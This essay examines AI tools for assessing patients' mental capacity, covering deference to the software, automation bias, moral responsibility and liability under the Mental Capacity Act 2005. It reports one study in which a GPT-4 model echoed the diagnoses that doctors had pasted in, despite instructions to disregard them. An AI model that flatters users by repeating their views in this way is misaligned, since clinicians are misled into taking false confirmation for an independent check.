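Suppose a hospital uses a program that estimates from a patient's record whether he has capacity. A doctor has talked to the man with the infection for twenty minutes and thinks he can decide about the antibiotic, but the program rates him as probably unable to. If she follows the program, somebody else will decide for him, but if she overrules it, she may be letting a confused man refuse the drug that would save him.

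MacIntyre and colleagues considered this kind of conflict in 2023. They did not think AI was ready to replace clinicians in assessing capacity, but they expected it to be useful well before it could replace them. They also doubted that the clinician should always have the last word.

### A screen, a check on bias and a guide to questions

Even well-trained people find capacity hard to judge, so MacIntyre and colleagues think a tool could help without being as accurate as software that reads chest X-rays.

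MacIntyre and colleagues see the most promise in screening. A program would read the record and the assessment request, and warn the psychiatrist if assessments in similar cases had almost never affected the patient's care. The psychiatrist could then ask the team whether this one was worth doing. Screening matters to them because they regard an assessment as an intervention with its own side effects, and the burden of needless assessments falls disproportionately on racial minorities and patients with limited social capital.

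However, an assessment that changes nothing may still have been worthwhile, because a finding of capacity can protect a refusal that the team was inclined to override. Past requests for assessment cover only patients whose capacity somebody doubted, and clinicians overlook more than half of the inpatients who lack capacity. MacIntyre and colleagues also suggest sorting patients into high, medium and low risk of lacking capacity. A hospital that did this for every inpatient could find some of the patients clinicians overlook.

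A program might also warn a clinician about biases that have affected similar cases. MacIntyre and colleagues are wary of this because software trained on human decisions can magnify human bias while appearing objective. They cite a study in which models identified patients' self-reported race from medical images so degraded that experts often could not do the same. Deleting race from the record would therefore not guarantee that it had no effect on the output. They also worry that a doctor who relies on software to catch her prejudices will stop examining them herself.

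A good use of a decision-support tool is to suggest what the clinician should ask. If cognitive impairment seems the likely problem, the clinician can concentrate on that. If the patient simply knows little about medicine, the clinician can explain the treatment again in plainer words. Clinicians commonly overestimate how much health information their patients can follow, so some apparent incapacity results from a poor explanation. This use requires very little trust in the tool, because the clinician can ask the patient and hear the answer.

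Their claim about disagreement is more controversial. If a model has proved consistently more accurate than doctors, a doctor who overrules it could make her patients worse off. They write that ignoring such a model may be like a primary physician ignoring a radiologist's reading, or a trainee dismissing a supervising doctor's directions.

### The case for deference

The argument behind these comparisons has three premises:

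- The tool is more accurate than the clinician.
- Accuracy is what matters in this judgement.
- The clinician cannot tell when the tool is wrong.

If all of these claims are true, the clinician should adopt the tool's output whenever the two disagree. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) traces versions of this view to earlier papers on diagnosis. In one of them, Bjerring and Busch think that a doctor's duty to form accurate beliefs requires deference, though they fear it would make medicine less centred on the patient.

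Suppose, as an invented example, that the tool is right about 90 patients in every 100, the doctor is right about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients, and the tool will be right about 18 of them. The doctor gets 80 right if she always trusts her own judgement and 90 if she always defers. To get more than 90 right, she has to recognise some of the tool's mistakes. If she overruled it seven times and was right five times, the total would rise to 93.

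Because capacity has no independent test, a "more accurate" tool is one that agrees with an expert panel more often than the doctor does. If such a tool disagrees with her, she has reason to doubt her judgment where the experts agree with one another, but much less where the tool matches only a majority, since some of the experts share her view. No tool yet has enough evidence behind it to justify deferring to it. The models in the Turkish guardianship study worked from specialists' written findings, and nobody compared their results with the judgments of ward doctors who had met the same people.

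An assessment also has purposes besides accuracy. A doctor who finds that a patient's capacity is impaired has to find out why, and whether she can restore it. If the man doesn't understand because nobody has explained the infection in words he uses, a tool that rates him as lacking capacity this morning may be correct, but a doctor who deferred to it and stopped there would still have wronged him. He may also object to software judging his mind, and MacIntyre and colleagues knew of no established way to obtain patients' consent to its use.

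A defender of deference could reply that the doctor can explain the treatment again, treat any delirium, and then defer to the tool's new assessment of whether the patient has capacity. MacIntyre and colleagues even expect software to become better than doctors at identifying the causes of incapacity. The reply is a good one if the tool receives new evidence each time, but someone still has to talk with the patient to get that evidence.

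A doctor's best reason for overruling a tool is usually information the tool did not have. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024) gives the example of a chess program that marks a queen sacrifice as a blunder, although the player knows that this opponent plays badly without a queen. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a tool that recommends a full dose of blood thinner for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, because similar patients did best on it. The doctor prefers to wait and monitor the patient, who has described bad experiences with such drugs and a fear of bleeding. In a capacity assessment, the record may state that a patient gave confused answers, while the doctor knows that he wasn't wearing his hearing aid.

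A confident doctor may find a reason to treat every patient as an exception. If she overruled the tool in all 26 disagreements, she would be back to 80 correct judgements. To overrule it, she should therefore be able to name a specific fact, explain which ability it bears on, and show that it was missing from the tool's input. A feeling that the patient "seems fine" is not enough. She can also add the fact and run the tool again. If the output doesn't change, she has a stronger reason to ask a colleague. She should enter the observation about the hearing aid but not her conclusion that he has capacity, or the new output may repeat her opinion.

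### When agreement adds nothing

MedEthEx is designed to base its advice on the doctor's own judgement of the patient. If she enters that a refusal is fully autonomous, the program advises her to accept it, and she may feel that this confirms her judgement, even though nobody else has examined him. The same thing can happen when she gives a chatbot a note that begins "patient has capacity".

A language model's output may also follow the user's opinion even when its instructions forbid this. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, though the model had instructions to disregard them in its own analysis. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's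 list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model produced its list before the doctor answered. The sample was small and the model is now old, but a doctor who took that agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

Another invented example shows how much independence is worth. Suppose half of a group of borderline patients have capacity, and two assessors are each right 80% of the time. If both find that a patient has capacity and their mistakes are independent, the probability that he does is:

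(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

Now suppose the second assessor repeats the first one's answer 90% of the time and makes an independent judgement only in the remaining 10%. The probability is then:

(0.8 × 0.98) ÷ (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.92) = 0.81

| Second assessor | Chance that the patient has capacity when every assessor finds that he does | How many of the first assessor's 20 mistakes per 100 patients the second contradicts |
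|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | None |
| Independent | 94% | 16 |
| Usually repeats the first answer | 81% | 1 or 2 |

A tool's assessment is close to independent only if the doctor did not supply or filter the evidence it uses. A model that scored a recording of the interview would be more independent than one that worked from the doctor's summary.

However, clinicians and tools can make the same mistakes even when they rely on separate evidence, because some cases are hard for both. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software for diagnosing lung disease in which pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the software. It had apparently misled them in only 12 readings,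 and in the other 81 it failed to help them correct a wrong diagnosis.

Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that a doctor needs to justify agreement with a tool as much as disagreement, because the two may have reached the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. Hirmiz replies that the reasons need not match. In his example, a couple who both prefer the red velvet cake at a tasting should order it, even if one likes the texture and the other the sweetness. This reasoning holds when the doctor and the tool have each assessed the patient, but a tool that works from the doctor's own judgement of the patient has not made a separate assessment.

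### What doctors do with wrong advice

Several experiments have deliberately given doctors bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

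The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their average includes three cases with no planted error, so the drop in the three cases with errors was probably larger.

Warnings about a model's reliability can help doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the real benefit could be small. A similar light for capacity assessments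 would be less useful if all the models worked from the same summary written by the doctor.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by a tool's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The study shows how strong the effect can be, but a real product might mislead people much less often.

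Other results are milder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, found much weaker evidence of automation bias in those where experts did their usual work than in those where paid online workers did unfamiliar tasks.

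*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would have caught a serious mistake, because the trial was not designed to mislead them.

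Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, asked 17 trainee GPs in Germany how they check AI output. The trainees typically formed their own view first and then used AI to confirm or challenge it, sometimes because they had no senior colleague to ask. They checked its answers mainly against guidelines and what they already knew. One said "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge" to notice a mistake, and three recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly swayed by AI.

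### From diagnosis to capacity

These studies mostly concern diagnosis, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. The size of the effects may not carry over to capacity assessments, but the tendency to defer to the tool probably will, and it could be stronger. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A doctor can look up a drug's side effects, but she can't look up whether a patient believes what she has told him. She is also less likely to learn from her mistakes about capacity. A wrong diagnosis often comes to light when the treatment fails, whereas a patient who wrongly loses the right to decide may recover and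 go home without anyone noticing the error.

On the other hand, if the clinician has time, she can go back and ask the patient, which is a better check than any trainee GP had for a rare diagnosis.

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) examined decisions closer to consent. NHS doctors used a simulated AI tool in mock consultations with actors about whether to start insulin or have a caesarean. They generally preferred a version that supplied relevant facts, such as risk figures, to versions that recommended a treatment. One doctor complained that a recommendation took no account of the woman's trauma from her last delivery. Some doctors began to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the tool, and one reported second-guessing herself "quite a lot".

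Lawton and colleagues conclude that clinicians should not treat a tool as a senior colleague, whereas MacIntyre and colleagues compare one to the senior doctor in charge. The two positions are compatible because MacIntyre and colleagues were imagining a model that had proved better than doctors, while Lawton and colleagues were writing about current and near-future tools. For now, Lawton and colleagues' advice is right for capacity assessments.

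### Rules for handling disagreement

As with AI-written notes, the doctor could write down her own judgement before she looks at the tool's output. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) warns that doctors may otherwise consult the machine first and fit their diagnosis to its answer.

The trial evidence does not clearly support having doctors judge first when they make a diagnosis. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they did significantly better when the model answered first. But that model scored at least as well as the doctors on these cases, so its influence usually helped them, and nobody has shown that a capacity tool performs as well as clinicians. Judging first also leaves a record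 of what the doctor thought before the software could influence her. She must keep her answer out of the tool's input, because the tool may otherwise repeat it as if it were a second opinion.

A hospital could also require written reasons for overruling a tool. This would discourage doctors from ignoring a sound warning out of haste or pride. But if following the tool requires no explanation, a tired doctor will tend to follow it, and Lawton and colleagues fear that some will do so to protect themselves from blame. Hirmiz, however, thinks that disagreeing with a tool calls for more justification than agreeing with it. For capacity, it would be better to require reasons from anyone who takes a decision away from a patient, whether or not a tool agrees. They should explain which ability the patient lacks and how they know, and the tool's rating should not count as a reason.

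*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor need do nothing more if the tool confirms her diagnosis, but asks another doctor if its answer is too different from hers. Hirmiz objects that this wastes the tool when it has detected something most doctors would miss, because the second doctor may well miss it too. The rule also treats trivial and grave decisions alike. Hirmiz thinks doctors should take a conflicting output seriously without automatically deferring to it, and respond according to the stakes.

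The rule has another weakness in capacity assessments. If the tool worked from the first doctor's note, it will nearly always agree with her, so the second doctor will rarely be called. A hospital should adopt the rule only for a tool that uses evidence other than that note. The second doctor should examine the patient as well as the file, and give an opinion before learning what the first doctor and the tool concluded.

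Under the most cautious rule, the tool can trigger a fuller assessment by a clinician but never replace one, so no output is enough to establish that a patient lacks capacity. The main risk is to patients who do not trigger an alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found in an experiment with clinical cases that withholding the tool's doubtful predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Staff would need to understand that a patient who triggers no alert may still lack capacity.

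### The costs of the two mistakes

Doctors who wrongly find that a patient lacks capacity take away a decision that was his and may treat him against his will. The opposite error leaves him to bear the consequences of a choice he was unable to make.

Suppose that, on some common scale, wrongly taking over a decision costs 30, wrongly accepting one costs 10, and a full assessment costs 1. Assume for simplicity that the assessment always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the patient lacks capacity, the doctor should:

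- accept his decision without a full assessment if 10 × p is less than 1, so p is below 10%
- take over without a full assessment only if 30 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p is above about 97%
- assess him fully in every other case.

A clinician might use a tool that correctly classifies 90% of patients with capacity and 90% of those without it, on a ward where 26% of patients lack capacity. If the tool rates a patient as having capacity, the chance that he lacks it falls to about 4%. If it rates him as lacking capacity, the chance rises to only about 76%. With these values, the clinician could rely on a rating of "has capacity" to skip an assessment, but not on a rating of "lacks capacity" to take over the patient's decision. This supports MacIntyre and colleagues' hope that software could spare some patients a needless assessment.

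The man with the infection would not be one of them. He will probably die if he refuses the antibiotic, so wrongly accepting his refusal might do 100 units of harm instead of 10. The doctor should then assess him fully unless the chance that he lacks capacity is below 1%, and that chance is still 4% after a reassuring output. The harm values are invented, but whenever an assessment is a small burden compared with the harm of either mistake, a tool would have to be almost infallible to justify overriding a patient without an assessment.

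The calculation also leaves out his brother's threat. Even if the tool is right that the man has capacity, the doctor still has to see him alone before she accepts his refusal.

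## Moral responsibility for the decision

Suppose the doctor trusts the tool's rating and accepts the man's refusal without seeing him alone, and the man dies. His brother is the person most to blame, but the doctor, the hospital and the company that made the tool may each have been able to prevent the death. Whether any of them deserves blame is a separate question from whether a court would make them pay. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that moral accountability and legal liability can each exist without the other.

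### Control and foresight

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance excuses him unless it is his own fault, for instance because he ignored a sign about what the button did. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leads to such culpable ignorance a "benighting act". A doctor may commit one by never speaking to a patient alone, and so failing to learn that the patient is being coerced.

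On a stricter view, John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he ignored the sign. A doctor who never thought about coercion would then be less to blame than one who thought about it and did not bother to check. Critics reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking, which is a good reason to hold professionals responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen.

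Philosophers also disagree about how specific this foresight must be. Some say that John must have been able to foresee an injury like Mary's, while others say it is enough that he could foresee that someone might get hurt. The difference matters for software companies, which know that their products will sometimes be wrong but not when.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, distinguish prospective responsibility, a duty to see that something is done well, from retrospective responsibility, being answerable for how it went. The doctor has a prospective responsibility to find out whether the man is under pressure. Whether she is retrospectively responsible for his death depends largely on how well she carried out that duty.

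A clinician may owe an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should still apologise and explain what happened. According to the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to prevent it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would expect to be there owes no explanation, because he had no obligation to guard against breaking it.

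### The view that only the clinician answers

Makers of clinical software often describe its output as advice. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said Watson, which ranked cancer treatments, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". On this view the clinician answers for the result, because she makes the decision and part of her job is to notice bad advice. A 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 13 papers that leave responsibility with the clinician. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that she cannot transfer her accountability to a system incapable of moral choice.

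That last point is correct, but the people who built or bought the system may also be responsible. Smith and colleagues mainly object that the clinician often cannot notice the bad advice, since hospitals buy such tools to reach conclusions that she cannot. She is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a right one, yet she has no way to tell which is which.

This objection is weaker for judgements about consent than for those about cancer treatment. A clinician who doubts a capacity rating can talk to the patient, and anyone can work through MedEthEx's four clauses by hand. The clinician-only view is therefore fairly plausible for tools that reason from her own answers, but much less plausible when she relies on a summary of a conversation she did not hear.

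### Sharing responsibility with the developer

Smith and colleagues argue that the companies that build decision-support tools share responsibility. By choosing to build a tool that will influence patients' care, a company takes on a duty of care towards them. It can also foresee that busy clinicians will accept some harmful outputs, so it meets both conditions for responsibility.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals had treated them so intensively that few died. Nobody used the model on patients, but a hospital that did might have sent people with asthma home. Smith and colleagues would hold both the clinician and the company that developed it responsible, since the clinician should know that asthma is dangerous and the company should have anticipated the error. A warning that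 the tool can be wrong would reduce the company's responsibility but not remove it, because the company also knows that clinicians won't catch every error.

One objection is that this argument would also blame the publisher of a medical textbook, who can foresee that the book contains errors and that some readers will act on them. The best reply is that a company is to blame only if it neglected a reasonable precaution against a kind of error it could foresee. Smith and colleagues accept that a company that takes its duty seriously may protect itself from blame with such precautions.

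A more practical worry is that when several parties are responsible, each can blame the others. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) use the title phrase for situations in which several agents are candidates for responsibility. But blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. If a developer and a doctor could each have prevented a death and neither tried, the doctor is no less to blame because the developer also failed.

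### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is morally responsible for a machine's errors. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can sufficiently control and predict it. In his view, nobody can do this for a machine that changes its own rules as it learns, so its errors leave a responsibility gap. Habli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about health care. According to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), they hold that none of the people involved "robustly fulfill the traditional conditions of moral accountability".

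*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A more accurate AI system classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it, and the patient dies. It is hard to blame him for choosing the option with the better odds. Lang and colleagues think nobody is fully responsible for anticipating which patients such a tool will misdiagnose, explaining its output, accounting for the harm or preventing a repeat.

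Ezio Di Nucci and Daniel Tigard deny that there is a gap. Di Nucci argues that a person who delegates a task stays responsible for the result. Tigard adds that doctors' reasoning is often opaque too, and that we hold them responsible anyway. Lang and colleagues reply that the radiologist was trying to work out whose judgement to trust, not simply handing over a task. They also argue that causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it.

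Giubilini's distinction settles much of this dispute. The radiologist may be blameless, but he is still answerable for the decision and must explain why he deferred. The gap in blame is also narrower than Matthias's argument implies, because many medical tools do not learn in use. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, notes that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration were approving only systems with frozen parameters.

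Lang and colleagues propose that people voluntarily take on the missing responsibility. Hospitals and clinicians would explain the tools' outputs and account for harm, while developers would anticipate and correct errors. Lang and colleagues say that refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, which is awkward. It would be simpler to treat these tasks as duties of the people who sell and use the tools, and to blame those who neglect them.

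### What the hospital could foresee

A hospital chooses the product, sets up its templates and decides how long appointments last, so it can be responsible for misuse that it should have expected. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu say that before introducing a tool, hospitals should check that there is a scientific case for the intended use, look for ways it could fail locally, and weigh its benefits against its harms.

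Allen and colleagues apply this to Consent-GPT, the proposed chatbot for surgical consent. They warn that it may miss non-verbal signs that a patient lacks capacity or is under duress. They still suggest that, after an initial period in which the surgeon reviews every consent, review could be limited to conversations that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient has flagged as difficult. That seems insufficient for detecting coercion. A frightened patient who has rehearsed her answers may have a smooth conversation that no one flags, and a hospital that adopted this rule could foresee missing such patients.

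The hospital's best defence is that it cannot inspect the software's workings and must rely on what the supplier says. This is a fair defence against hidden technical faults but not against misuse, which managers can recognise just by reading the form and knowing how their wards operate. Blaming "the hospital" can also allow every individual in it to avoid responsibility. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) finds that hospitals' duties to monitor these tools remain poorly specified. Naming the manager who approved the tool and the one who monitors it would remedy this.

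### One refusal, three failures

A woman has early breast cancer, and her partner has told her that if she has surgery, he will throw her out and she will not see her children. She refuses the operation and the hospital accepts her refusal. By the time she leaves him, the cancer has spread. He is the main wrongdoer, but the hospital might have missed his threat in any of three ways.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What they could have foreseen |
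|---|---|---|
| The clinician entered "no external pressure" in an ethics advisor without seeing the woman alone | The clinician, and the hospital if it gave her no time or private room | A controlled patient may not speak freely in front of her partner |
| The ethics advisor had no question about pressure | The developer, the hospital that bought it, and the clinician | Some patients refuse because of a threat |
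| An AI summary left out the woman's remark that her partner "would never have me back" | The supplier, the hospital, the assessor who heard the remark, and the surgeon who relied on the summary | Summaries sometimes omit important things, though nobody could predict this omission |

When the clinician enters "no external pressure" without checking, the view that only she is responsible is nearly right. She did not know about the threat because she had not asked the patient's partner to leave. The program then handled her false answer correctly. Its developer is modestly at fault for leaving out the question "Did you see the patient alone?" If the clinician had already told her managers that ten-minute appointments made private conversations impossible, they would bear much of the blame.

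If the program has no question about pressure, the developer and the hospital are much more to blame. There is no responsibility gap, because voluntariness is a basic condition of consent and anyone who read the form could see that it was missing. If the manual states that the program does not assess voluntariness, the developer is less to blame, and the hospital is more to blame if it told staff that a completed form counted as a full assessment. The clinician is still partly responsible, because she knows that consent must be voluntary whether or not a form mentions it.

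Staff may not notice how much a tool's design contributed to a decision. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), an AI system limited the options of people overseeing another system to six, four, two or one. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible.

The missing remark comes closest of these failures to a true gap in responsibility, because probably nobody can say why the model dropped it. But the supplier could have tested how often its summaries omit remarks about relatives, and if it never did, it is to blame for that. The assessor heard the remark, so she is plainly at fault if she skimmed the draft for two minutes. She is much less at fault if she read it carefully, since careful reviewers also miss errors. The surgeon had no way of knowing what the summary left out, but he could have talked to the woman himself.

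Suppose the supplier had tested its product, the assessor had checked the draft, and the surgeon had seen the woman alone and asked about her partner, but she was too frightened to tell the surgeon about the coercion. In that case only the partner deserves blame, though the hospital still owes her an explanation.

### The liability sink

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues fear that clinicians will absorb liability for systems they did not design and cannot fully understand, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Smith and colleagues use a similar term, "moral crumple zone", for a person who takes blame that belongs partly to others.

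Clinicians already expect to be held responsible. When Lawton and colleagues asked doctors after mock consultations who would be liable if something went wrong, several answered "Me". A member of their patient panel said people would always look to blame a person, "not a thing". *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that in surveys the public mostly holds physicians responsible, whereas physicians more often point to developers and institutions. The doctors in the mock consultations may have been predicting that they would be blamed, without thinking it fair.

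Part of the doctor's complaint is only legal. A patient may sue the doctor and her employer because their fault is easier to prove than a defect in software. If the law made the employer pay without finding anyone at fault, the doctor would have little moral complaint, because society would have chosen a convenient way to compensate patients.

A clinician has a moral complaint when she is blamed for a wrong she did not commit. The 2024 paper explains that her employer usually pays, but is liable for her negligence only if she is found to have been at fault. That finding can damage her reputation and health even if it costs her no money. Clinicians involved in errors can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and Lawton and colleagues expect recovery to be harder when nobody can learn why the system failed.

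A clinician who never saw the woman alone can fairly be blamed, and has grounds for complaint only if managers who made private conversations impossible escape blame. The surgeon who saw the woman alone and asked the right question has the strongest grounds to complain about being blamed, because he did everything he could reasonably do. Both can fairly be asked to explain their decisions, since that is part of the job.

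Lawton and colleagues compare clinicians with drivers of Tesla cars, whose Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact in many collisions. The comparison fits some hospital decisions, but an assessor usually has time to question the patient again. A hospital that wants to hold the assessor responsible for the result must protect that time, give her a private room and let her reopen a case after the form is complete.

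### What the patient is owed

When someone overrides or wrongly accepts a patient's decision, the patient is owed the name of a person who can explain why. That person should be the clinician who made the final decision, and should have spoken to the patient, because otherwise the clinician may be able to cite only the software's output. Naming one clinician need not create another liability sink, because explaining a decision doesn't mean accepting all the blame for it. The clinician can truthfully point to other causes, such as a hospital form that had no question about pressure on the patient.

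A patient whom the hospital has judged unable to reason or communicate needs a way to challenge that finding. He should not have to write a well-argued letter to get a second assessment. A nurse, friend or advocate should be able to ask for one. If treatment can safely wait, clinicians should postpone it until the second assessment is done.

This helps the woman with cancer much less. The hospital accepted a refusal she did not make freely, and she is unlikely to challenge it while her partner might find out. To protect her, someone has to see her alone before the decision, and staff have to be able to reopen the question afterwards without waiting for her to complain.

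Whether clinicians must tell patients that they used a tool is more disputed. Hatherley considers four arguments for such a duty and rejects all of them.

| Argument for telling patients | Hatherley's objection |
|---|---|
| The tool may be biased or unreliable, so patients should choose whether to accept the risk | The hospital should fix the tool or not use it, and doctors do not have to disclose their own biases |
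| Patients have a right to refuse AI in their care, which they cannot use if they don't know about it | The right is too broad, and hospitals would have to run a parallel service without AI |
| Many patients would decide differently if they knew | Doctors don't list everything that influences them, such as a half-remembered lecture, and patients may react to facts that should not matter |
| The tool may have values built in that the patient does not share, or give outputs that nobody can explain | Textbooks contain values too, and disclosure does not make an output explainable |

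Hatherley also fears that disclosure could protect hospitals from blame, since a hospital might use a poor tool and say that it had warned the patient. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians divided liability for a reaction to a drug prescribed by an AI agent among the developer, regulator, health system, clinician and patient. They did not treat the patient as meaningfully accountable because she had consented to the agent. This is mildly reassuring about how clinicians think, but it is little guide to what a hospital's lawyers would argue.

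Lawton and colleagues' 2025 white paper recommends leaving it to the clinician's informed discretion whether to tell patients that a tool was used. The doctors in their mock consultations often found it awkward to mention the tool, especially when they disagreed with it, and one of the actors playing patients said it "doesn't bother me what tools the Dr uses". For Allen and colleagues, the need for consent depends on whether patients use the tool directly. They would offer Consent-GPT as an option that patients could decline in favour of a human clinician, but would not require consent for tools that patients never encounter.

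Hatherley's objections are convincing for a program that reminds a doctor what to ask, and disclosing its use can be left to the doctor's discretion. They are weaker for a program that rates a particular patient's capacity, because it produces an assessment of that patient, which a half-remembered lecture does not. A patient who doesn't know that software rated him as confused cannot point out that it worked from a conversation in which he wasn't wearing his hearing aid. If a tool's output contributed to taking a decision away from a patient, the clinician should tell him so in private, or tell his representative if he cannot understand.

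## Legal and professional responsibility

A doctor who treats a patient against their will ordinarily commits a battery, even if the patient needs the treatment. If the patient lacks capacity, the doctor needs legal authority other than consent, and protection from liability in case she has misjudged the patient's capacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides both. No court appears to have decided how the Act applies to software that assesses capacity.

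### Whose belief counts in England and Wales

Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects someone who gives care or treatment to a person who may be unable to consent. Before acting, she must take reasonable steps to establish whether he lacks capacity to make the decision. When she acts, she must reasonably believe that he lacks it and that the care or treatment is in his best interests. Her legal position is then the same as if he had validly consented, even if he turns out to have had capacity.

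Each person who treats a patient without his consent needs separate protection from liability. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, a nurse sets up the drip and an assistant holds the patient's arm, each of them must reasonably believe that he lacks capacity. The nurse need not repeat the doctor's assessment, but she can no longer reasonably rely on it if the patient was confused at nine o'clock and is lucid at noon. A decision-support tool might give her a reason for her belief, but she must hold the belief herself, and she is the one he could sue.

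Despite this protection, a clinician is still liable for negligence, such as giving ten times the right dose, and may not override a valid and applicable advance decision. An advance decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment must be signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk.

Section 5 also covers the doctor only if she treats the patient in the belief that he lacks capacity. It does not apply if she wrongly finds that he has capacity and lets him refuse treatment. If he then died, his family could sue for negligence, and the court would ask whether a competent doctor could have assessed him as she did.

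Section 5 also does not help with the brother's threat, because it does not cover a man who has capacity and refuses out of fear. The High Court can protect vulnerable adults in that position under a separate power called its inherent jurisdiction. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out* (2026) links to a recent example, *Re X*. If a clinician lowered the man's capacity rating to make METHAD discount his refusal and then treated him by force, section 5 would not protect her, because she would not really believe that he lacked capacity.

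Breaching the Act can also cost a hospital money. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes a Welsh case in which a hospital failed to consult a patient's attorney, the person he had appointed to act for him, about life-sustaining treatment. The health board admitted acting unlawfully, and the court penalised it in costs because the man's care changed only after the attorney applied to the court. The attorney was a very experienced solicitor. Most relatives would find it much harder to bring such a case, so breaches like this rarely reach a judge. A capacity template with no box for an attorney could easily lead staff on a busy ward to commit the same breach.

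### Whether a tool's output could justify the belief

Derbyshire County Council's *Mental capacity*, a guide for the public, explains that the assessor should usually be the person who would be responsible for the decision if the patient lacked capacity. The assessor needs a reasonable belief on the balance of probabilities, not certainty. The Mental Capacity Act's 2007 Code of Practice allows the assessor to ask a psychiatrist or another professional for an opinion, but an assessor who intends to act must still reach the conclusion personally. A decision-support tool's output can hardly carry more authority than a psychiatrist's opinion.

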